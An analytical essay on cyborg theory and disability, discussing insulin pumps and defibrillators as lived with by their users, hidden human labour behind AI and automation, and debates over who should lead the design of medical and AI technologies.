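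The term corrects the medical model's picture of a faulty body and a sound machine that repairs it. It also departs from the dictionary definition Forlano quotes, in which a cyborg's abilities exceed normal human limits, because her devices only imperfectly do what her pancreas once did. But "disabled" doesn't mean quite the same thing for Forlano and her devices. A pump can malfunction, but it can't suffer from stigma or lose a job, so the word's social meaning applies only to her. An April commentary (Synapsis, 2026) describes Forlano's figure as a human being who becomes "increasingly machinic". This description leaves out part of what is new about the figure, which is that the machine is disabled too.

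Shew uses "technoableism" to mean the medical model applied with enthusiasm for gadgets. In technoableist stories, technology redeems disabled people, non-disabled helpers are the experts, and anyone who declines a device seems ungrateful. Earle and Shew's examples include Hugh Herr, a designer of computerised prosthetic legs, who says he doesn't see disability, only broken technology. His remark resembles the social model because it moves the fault out of the body, but the remedy is still a product for the disabled person to wear, and it leaves the steps in Petrozavodsk in place. Devices don't reliably win their users acceptance either. In surveys by Meyer and Asbrock that Earle and Shew cite, bionic devices led non-disabled people to see disabled people as more competent, though still less competent than their non-disabled peers, and as less warm.

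### Life with a defibrillator

Gill Haddow, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked 21 people with implanted cardiac defibrillators and 13 of their significant others what life with the implant was like. She recruited them through Britain's National Health Service and describes the results of the face-to-face interviews in her part of Haddow, Åsberg and Timeto's *Cyborg Figurations* (2023), where she calls the patients "everyday cyborgs". A defibrillator detects a dangerously fast heartbeat and gives a series of small shocks. It then checks the rhythm again and, if necessary, delivers a much larger one.

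She found two new kinds of vulnerability. One comes from the box, which bulges under the skin of the upper chest. People who had seldom noticed their bodies now felt the device when they lay down. One man, Timothy, never really got used to it and said that "your body shouldn't have a square lump like that". Others came to accept it. Neil compared the implant to a ship gathering barnacles as tissue grew over it, while Stewart said it was like his shoes and "lets me be who I am". Stewart's wife also benefited, as she used to lie awake listening to his breathing before the operation.

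The shock is the other source of vulnerability, because it is painful and the patient cannot predict or prevent it. Haddow noticed that people attributed shocks to something they had done. Steven received his after trying to lift something very heavy, and he called it "my own fault". Timothy put his down to being a worrier. Haddow interprets these explanations as a way of regaining control, since a person who caused the shock is not only its victim. Cardiologists told her informally that ordinary activity, within reason, has little or nothing to do with when a device fires.

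Haddow concludes that people eventually, and repeatedly, overcome these vulnerabilities by getting used to them. Timothy's case suggests that some people may never do so. The study also can't separate the effects of the implant from those of heart disease, which is itself frightening. Haddow says the same of surveys that find anxiety and depression among defibrillator patients, although several of them did find more anxiety in patients whose devices had fired.

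The interviews also help in judging Earle and Shew's main proposal, that philosophers and designers should start from the expertise of disabled users. They argue that only cyborgs can adequately describe what being a cyborg is like, and they have good evidence that outsiders get it wrong. Non-disabled people who spend a day in a wheelchair as an exercise in empathy often come away more afraid of disability and with a lower opinion of disabled people's competence. At best they have experienced a disabled person's first day, without the years of practice or the struggle for benefits. Disabled people have also long designed things for themselves. From 1955 to 1989, readers of the *Toomey J. Gazette*, many of them paralysed by polio, shared plans for typing mouthsticks and for cars that could carry a wheeled bed.

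Steven's experience shows the limits of this expertise. He knows what a shock feels like and what it did to his confidence, and no cardiologist can correct him on that, but he was probably wrong about what caused the shock. Earle and Shew's argument is strongest on what a device is like to live with, what it should do and whether anyone wants it, which designers most often decide without asking users. A user's account is also evidence about the medical cause of an event, but it needs checking like any other evidence.

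### The case for a broad definition

Stewart's remark about his shoes can also support the claim that everyone is a cyborg. If an implant can become as ordinary as shoes, perhaps shoes were always more like implants than people think. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose view Earle and Shew summarise, argues that humans have always been cyborgs because relying on clothing, housing and agriculture is part of being human. Hartblay uses the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's older example of a blind man walking with a stick. Bateson thought it senseless to ask whether the man's self begins at the handle, at the tip or halfway up, because the stick is part of the circuit he uses to find his way.

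Hartblay uses this idea politically, and her use of it seems to me the best reason for keeping the definition broad. She observes that people treat eyeglasses and iPhones as unremarkable, while wheelchairs and speech aids attract wary glances. If only disabled people count as cyborgs, everyone else can go on appearing self-sufficient. A broad definition shows that they rely on equipment too. Hartblay herself had moved around Petrozavodsk easily without noticing that this was an advantage, even while collecting interviews about how hard it was for others to go out.

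This argument has the advantage of making non-disabled people account for themselves. But Hartblay needs only the claim that everyone depends on technology, which Earle accepts when he writes about the care networks that all people rely on. Going on to call everyone a cyborg adds little and conceals how unequal the dependence is. According to Shift Space's *Cyborg Realities, Cyborg Imaginaries, Cyborg Revolutions*, disabled people can lose a software-based device overnight when its maker goes out of business. A phone owner whose phone stopped working for the same reason could buy another. The word "cyborg" is more useful for people who can't replace their devices this way, though cases such as very strong glasses will make the boundary unclear.

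### Gender and race in "Troubling Cyborgs"

Forlano and Glabau take up objections to their subject in the chapter "Troubling Cyborgs", whose sections include "The Problem with Cyborg Theory", "Black Cyborgs / White Cyborgs" and "Disabled Cyborgs". The publisher promises perspectives from critical race, feminist and disability thinkers. Their names do not appear in its description or in the table of contents, though words such as "tryborg" hint at some of them. Forlano and other writers on cyborgs have developed arguments about gender and race elsewhere, and both arguments count against treating all cyborgs alike.

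The argument about gender starts with Weise's artificial leg. In "Common Cyborg", a 2018 essay that Earle and Shew quote, Weise describes waiting until the last moment before sleep to take the leg off, because she is a woman who lives alone and has had a stalker. She asks, "How would I run? How would I fight back?" Earle and Shew use the passage to show that a device matters even when its owner isn't wearing it. The passage also shows that a device's importance depends on what its owner may have to do, and Weise could have to escape from an attacker at night. A man with an identical leg who has never had reason to fear a stalker would take it off with less thought.

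Gender helps explain the fear, although men have stalkers too, because women face this danger more often and many learn to plan for it before anything has happened. The same reasoning weakens Earle's contrast with glasses, since a very short-sighted woman in Weise's flat might also keep her glasses on until the last moment.

Popular images of cyborgs show little of this. Haddow describes the best-known film cyborgs, the Terminator and RoboCop, as violent, hyper-masculine and without recognisable emotion. Earle and Shew found that image searches for "cyborg" return muscular men with square jaws and slim women who could pass for white, with metal or white plastic parts. People who picture cyborgs this way are unlikely to see a frightened woman on crutches as one, or someone who is pregnant, though Forlano and Glabau's chapter on bodies includes a section titled "Gestational Labor".

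On race, Forlano's 2017 essay relies on the Black studies scholar Alexander Weheliye. He argues that no part of modern humanity has escaped racialisation, the process that sorts people into humans, "not-quite-humans" and nonhumans. Being human has therefore meant something different to people who were denied full human status. Theorists who celebrate moving beyond the human tend to assume that everyone was counted as human to begin with. The descendants of people whom slaveholders bought and sold as equipment may not find it liberating to hear that the line between person and machine has broken down. Weheliye therefore draws attention to places such as plantations, internment camps and reservations, and to the small movements and interrupted dreams of freedom that persisted in them.

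Forlano acknowledges that Weheliye draws on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's idea of the "posthuman", not specifically on Haraway's cyborg. Forlano extends the argument to cyborgs, and this extension seems sound against the claim that "we are all cyborgs", because anyone who makes that claim has to say what "we" were before. It is less damaging to Haraway, who had already rejected a single human essence.

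Forlano then applies the argument to herself. People read her as white, and she lists what helps to keep her alive: a tenured job, health insurance, thousands of dollars a year for supplies and a specialist five minutes' walk from her flat. Her education also persuaded her doctor that she was responsible enough to manage the disease independently. This last item is the most revealing, because a doctor can judge character unfairly without noticing. Forlano adds that diabetes disproportionately affects people of colour in the United States. This is true of diabetes as a whole, most of which is type 2, but type 1, the kind she has, is most common among white Americans. A closer test of her argument would compare people with type 1 diabetes to see which of them doctors trust with a pump.

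## Artificial intelligence, automation and the work of keeping machines running

Forlano and Glabau offer cyborg theory as a way to examine claims about automation, robots and AI. The 28-page chapter "Cyborg Labor" comes straight after the Introduction and has two main sections, "Automation Takes Work" and "Reimagining the Future of Work". One of the ten statements in the conclusion is "Cyborgs Take Work". Judging by these headings, Forlano and Glabau's conversation on The Podcast for Social Research and shanaqui's review, they argue in the chapter that people do a great deal of hidden work behind systems that appear to run by themselves, and that low-paid workers who keep their jobs may have to adapt to machines.

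### Hidden work

Such work is older than AI. The Voder, a speech synthesiser from the 1930s, produced sentences only when trained operators, the "Voderettes", played the sounds on keys. The press and public still took it for a more or less autonomous machine with its own voice. *Review of My Book “Waiting for Robots” in the MIT Technology Review* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a reviewer's comparison between the Voder and present-day AI. Casilli argues that all modern automation, however sophisticated, still needs human input. Audiences could see the Voderettes, whereas companies now usually choose to hide the people involved.

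In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) describe these people as workers on online platforms who label data, moderate content and check facts, often for low pay and in precarious conditions. A labeller might draw boxes around pedestrians in thousands of street photographs so that a model can learn to recognise them. A moderator might watch violent videos that a filter could not classify. Their term "heteromation" comes from Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who coined it in 2014 for systems that look automatic but depend on human labour. Nemer and Sobral write that this labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They trace it to global economic inequality as well as to companies' search for cheap workers.

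Other workers are visible, but their jobs have changed to suit a machine. A review in The Spectator Australia describes the journalist O'Connor's visit to an Amazon warehouse near Birmingham, where thousands of robots carry shelves to human pickers, who used to go to the shelves themselves. O'Connor also interviewed translators who now spend much of their time correcting machine translations. According to Inside Story, one told her that this takes more mental effort than translating and is less rewarding. Another compared it to counting to a hundred while someone whispers random numbers in your ear.

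In *Feminism, Disability, and the Politics of Technology with Laura Forlano*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Forlano describes something similar as "formatting humans to fit computational systems". Her everyday example is the way people change their speech when they talk to Siri or Alexa. This takes very little effort, and anyone who finds it annoying can stop. The same adjustment matters much more for a warehouse picker, who can't stop without giving up the job.

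### Critical data studies

In *Living in an Algorithmic Error*, an article for the *International Journal of Design*, Forlano (2026) says that she and Glabau take a "critical data studies" approach to AI in the book. This approach treats data and algorithms as products of particular people, places, labour and interests. Forlano lists eleven words that it would emphasise, spelled to highlight the letters AI, as in "SituAIted", "MateriAI", "LAIbor" and "BiAIsed". The others are disabled, made, contextual, infrastructural, local, temporal and communal. She doesn't define them in the article, but most have familiar meanings in STS, and machine translation can illustrate four of them.

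An analyst who treats a translation system as situated finds out where its texts came from and where people use it. A model that learned mainly from official documents and websites will probably handle formal French better than the speech of a village whose language has little written literature. An analyst who treats the system as material looks at its chips, electricity and waste. Forlano's own example is that with her newer glucose sensor, she throws away a bigger piece of plastic every ten days.

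The analyst counts as "labour" the translators whose past work supplied the training data, the people who rated the model's early attempts and those who now correct its output. Bias is the easiest of the four to test. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and early translation systems tended to translate it as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. An analyst can run a few hundred such sentences through a system and count how often each English pronoun appears.

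The list omits accuracy and benefit. An analyst could trace every text, chip and worker behind a translation system and still not know whether it had translated a medicine label correctly. The machine Forlano criticises also keeps her alive, so her own case shows why this omission is serious for an approach to medical technology.

### The insulin pump as a feedback loop

The case comes from Forlano's later work, not the joint book. The book's chapter on bodies does, however, have a section titled "Intimate Infrastructures", her phrase for such devices. She began using an insulin pump and glucose sensor in about 2013. In 2018 the manufacturer introduced a "smart" system that adjusted the insulin automatically, and she used it until 2022. Gecan (2020), in *AI and Sleepless Nights*, identifies it as Medtronic's MiniMed 670G.

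A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to the pump. An algorithm in the pump compares the reading with a target and raises or lowers the flow of insulin through a thin tube into the body. The insulin changes the glucose level, the sensor detects the change, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike the loop that Clynes and Kline planned for astronauts, Forlano's needed her attention in several places. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells instead of in the blood, and its readings drift, so she had to calibrate it with finger-prick blood readings. Users also have to enter meals into this kind of pump, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly for the pump to catch up with food by itself. When the algorithm reached a limit, the pump prompted her to check it. At 8:20 one evening, it alerted her that it had been delivering the maximum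 for four hours and needed a blood reading to stay in automatic mode. This prompt is sensible, because four hours at the maximum may mean that the sensor is wrong or the insulin isn't getting through.

### Alerts, sleep and survival

Forlano transcribed the pump's alarm history for July 2019, which contained 286 alerts, about nine a day. She classes 65 of them, or 23 per cent, as urgent medical matters that needed treatment. The other 221 were instructions to take care of the machine. In her extract for 7 July, the pump prompted her three times to calibrate between 6:06 and 8:16 a.m., and then the sensor expired. She put in a new one, lost the signal, regained it and waited about two hours for the sensor to warm up before calibrating again. Only two of the day's 13 listed notifications were about low glucose.

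The totals make the division between body and machine look cleaner than it is. Forlano says that keeping the pump working is also medically urgent, because a neglected sensor or an empty reservoir soon affects her body. The 221 alerts are better evidence of how much upkeep the treatment needed than of how much of that upkeep was pointless.

One of the alarms, "Alert on Low", went off when her glucose reading fell from 80 to 79 milligrams per decilitre. That drop might interrupt her sleep for several hours and leave her a "T1D zombie" (T1D is type 1 diabetes) the next day. A difference of one unit has no medical meaning, as sensors of that generation were typically off by around ten per cent, but an alarm needs a cut-off somewhere. Pumps of this kind generally let users change the low limit, though setting it to 70 would only move the problem to the difference between 70 and 69. A designer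 could do more by having the alarm take account of how fast the glucose is falling, or by requiring a low reading to last some minutes before the alarm sounds.

Between 2018 and 2022 Forlano could sleep through the night only a few times a week. She came to fear sleep and felt that she was "sleeping like a sensor", in short stretches that matched the device's schedule. In a 2020 essay that Gecan quotes, she says governments should make companies treat a device's psychological and social effects as risks. She also writes that device makers, unlike drug makers, don't have to run clinical trials of side effects before selling a product. That claim is too broad, since US regulators approved her own pump in 2016 after a trial with more than 120 people. But her complaint about sleep still holds, because a trial of a few months can't show the effects of four years of broken sleep.

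Life before the devices was worse in other ways. Forlano told The Good Robot that she used to wake drenched in sweat, too weak to fetch orange juice from a refrigerator a few steps away. Her face went numb while she was teaching. She often went to bed hoping not to fall into a diabetic coma. The devices nearly ended these severe lows, yet she says the system "keeping me alive is also ruining my life". It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the 2018 algorithm, since she already had a pump and sensor by then.

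The alert figures cover one person's use of a device, now old, over one month. Someone else's pump, or the same pump with different settings, could have produced far fewer or far more alerts. Many newer sensors need no routine calibration, which would remove some of the most frequent prompts in her extract. There is also no comparison with the work of managing diabetes by hand, which involves its own finger pricks, injections and night-time checks.

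Forlano responds to the point about newer devices by saying that she has learned not to wait for "the next version", because in her experience the problems change form and persist. After Mattel brought out a Barbie with type 1 diabetes, she enjoyed a joke circulating among diabetics in which the doll held up a sign reading "Sensor Error". She generally sees failure as "the norm", with people as much as with machines. Some kind of failure is normal in any device that someone wears for years, but failures can differ in how common and how harmful they are. A version that let her sleep would be an improvement even if it failed in other ways.

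### Is anything automated?

The first lesson Forlano draws from the pump is that "there is no such thing as 'automated.'" She sometimes could not tell whether the machine was taking care of her or she was taking care of it. The claim could mean that human labour goes into making and maintaining every system or, more strongly, that people must also keep tending every system while it is in use.

The weak claim is true, and the research on data workers supports it well. It is also true of a washing machine, which people had to design, build and install but which still saves its owner hours of scrubbing. Showing that labour exists doesn't show how much there is, who does it or on what terms. *Automation Is a Myth*, a book whose title makes the same claim, describes both highly paid development work and precarious piecework by "a digital underclass". The weak claim covers both groups, though only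 the pieceworkers are likely to need a union. Forlano makes it more useful by adding that AI systems need labour "of various kinds and amounts" and telling readers to find out who does it for the systems they use.

The pump supports the strong form, and so does an episode from August 2022, when Forlano woke at 3:30 in the morning with dangerously high blood sugar. She gave herself more insulin every half hour, but nothing changed. Eventually she guessed that none of it was reaching her and replaced the tubing. The tube had slid under the adhesive tape without ever entering her skin, and she had gone nearly 12 hours without insulin. Changing the dose could not have fixed this, so a person had to work out what was wrong and replace the part.

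AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, are harder to reconcile with the strong form. They now finish some programming and research tasks that would take a person several hours, without anyone tending them. They can also do some of the tending, such as watching a long computation overnight for signs of trouble, much as Forlano did for her pump.

So the strong form doesn't hold for every system, though it still describes many. The test is whether a person has to step in after the system has run unattended. The number of hours alone doesn't settle this, since Forlano's pump was also supposed to run for up to six hours between calibrations. Agents still fail at some of the tasks people give them, so someone has to choose the tasks, find the failures and decide what to do about them. This supervision may shrink as success rates rise, but it will probably shrink more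 slowly where a mistake can put someone in a coma.

Nemer and Sobral's examples include both making and tending. Labelling data is mostly part of making a system, while moderation and fact-checking are forms of tending because they continue for as long as people keep posting. But Nemer and Sobral are arguing against the image of AI as self-sufficient, and that argument can't show whether the human work behind each task is growing or shrinking. To find out, researchers would need to count the hours of labour per task over several years, including those worked by contractors whom companies don't list as staff.

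### Can AI be disabled?

Forlano put this question in the title of a 2023 article. Northeastern University's notice *Reframing disability as ‘a property of both humans and machines’* takes its heading from her proposal in that article. In the abstract of *Living Intimately with Machines*, a talk drawn from the article, Forlano wonders how the world might differ "if we understood both ourselves and our technologies to be disabled". This idea underlies her name for herself and her devices, the "disabled cyborg". If people expected machines to be limited and to need care, they might plan for repair.

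She doesn't mean the word as an insult to the machine. She told The Good Robot that disability, in the sense that disabled activists give to "crip", is "an expansion of what it means to be human" and not a lack, so she treats failure as material for new work. With the textile artist Sasha de Koninck, she turned the July 2019 alerts into a blue and orange knitted blanket bearing the words "Calibrate Now" and "Alert on Low". She also performs the alerts aloud in the bright synthetic voice of an eager AI assistant. The book's conclusion includes a related statement, "Cyborgs Celebrate the Glitch".

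The main difficulty is that when a machine fails, it usually does lack something. A tube that delivers no insulin expands nothing, and calling it disabled risks equating disability with defect again, which Forlano wants to escape. In *Embracing Ava*, a response to Forlano's question, McNamee (2026) is uneasy about this kind of language. People call AI's errors "hallucinations" and rank systems by how closely they match a human being, presumably a non-disabled one. McNamee thinks this resembles the way others have long disparaged disabled and neurodivergent people.

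McNamee then considers a possible future in which an AI is conscious. It would live in a world made for bodies, controlled by technicians who valued it only for its labour, and McNamee thinks it might count as disabled in the social sense. McNamee calls this speculative, and it doesn't apply to an insulin pump, which has no conscious mind to exclude. For present devices, "unreliable" and "in need of care" describe what Forlano has noticed without the confusion that "disabled" adds, though they would not have provoked as much discussion.

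### Who should lead the design

Forlano proposes that the people whom AI affects most, or is most likely to harm, should lead its development. She takes the principle from the disability justice group Sins Invalid. Earle and Shew similarly argue that disabled cyborgs must take part in producing the technologies they depend on. Forlano has reason to demand leadership rather than just consultation, because a company can interview users and still build what it had already planned. She co-wrote the 2020 paper "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" and repeats its warning in 2026.

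She supports the proposal by describing how pizza became harder to eat after one version of her system removed some options. Fatty food digests slowly, so many diabetics like to spread the insulin for it over several hours, which may be the kind of option she lost. An engineer might think that removing options made the system simpler and safer, but a designer with diabetes would have known how it would affect meals.

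Forlano's interest in participation predates the pump articles. Forlano and Halpern (2015) worked with labour advocates on how Americans imagine the future of work, and wanted them to engage with technology instead of treating it as a "black box". Generative AI has made participation more urgent. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, accept that it may help disabled and neurodivergent people with draining tasks such as outlining an essay or planning their time, but object that its rapid development and adoption largely bypass "meaningful civic input". This means companies can advertise a product as a benefit to disabled people without giving them any say in it.

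The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for those most affected, because they want different things. Forlano would like fewer alarms at night. The parent of a four-year-old with the same disease may want the alarm to sound early and often, as may someone who no longer feels low blood sugar coming on. In 2024 Forlano founded T1D/sign, which now has more than 30 members in five countries. These scholars, designers and artists are well placed to criticise a pump but unlikely to represent diabetics who can't afford one. Designers can settle some disagreements about a pump by letting each user choose the alarm limit. Disagreements about a general chatbot are harder to settle because it affects the workers who label its data as well as its users, and paying the labellers more may raise the price for a disabled subscriber.
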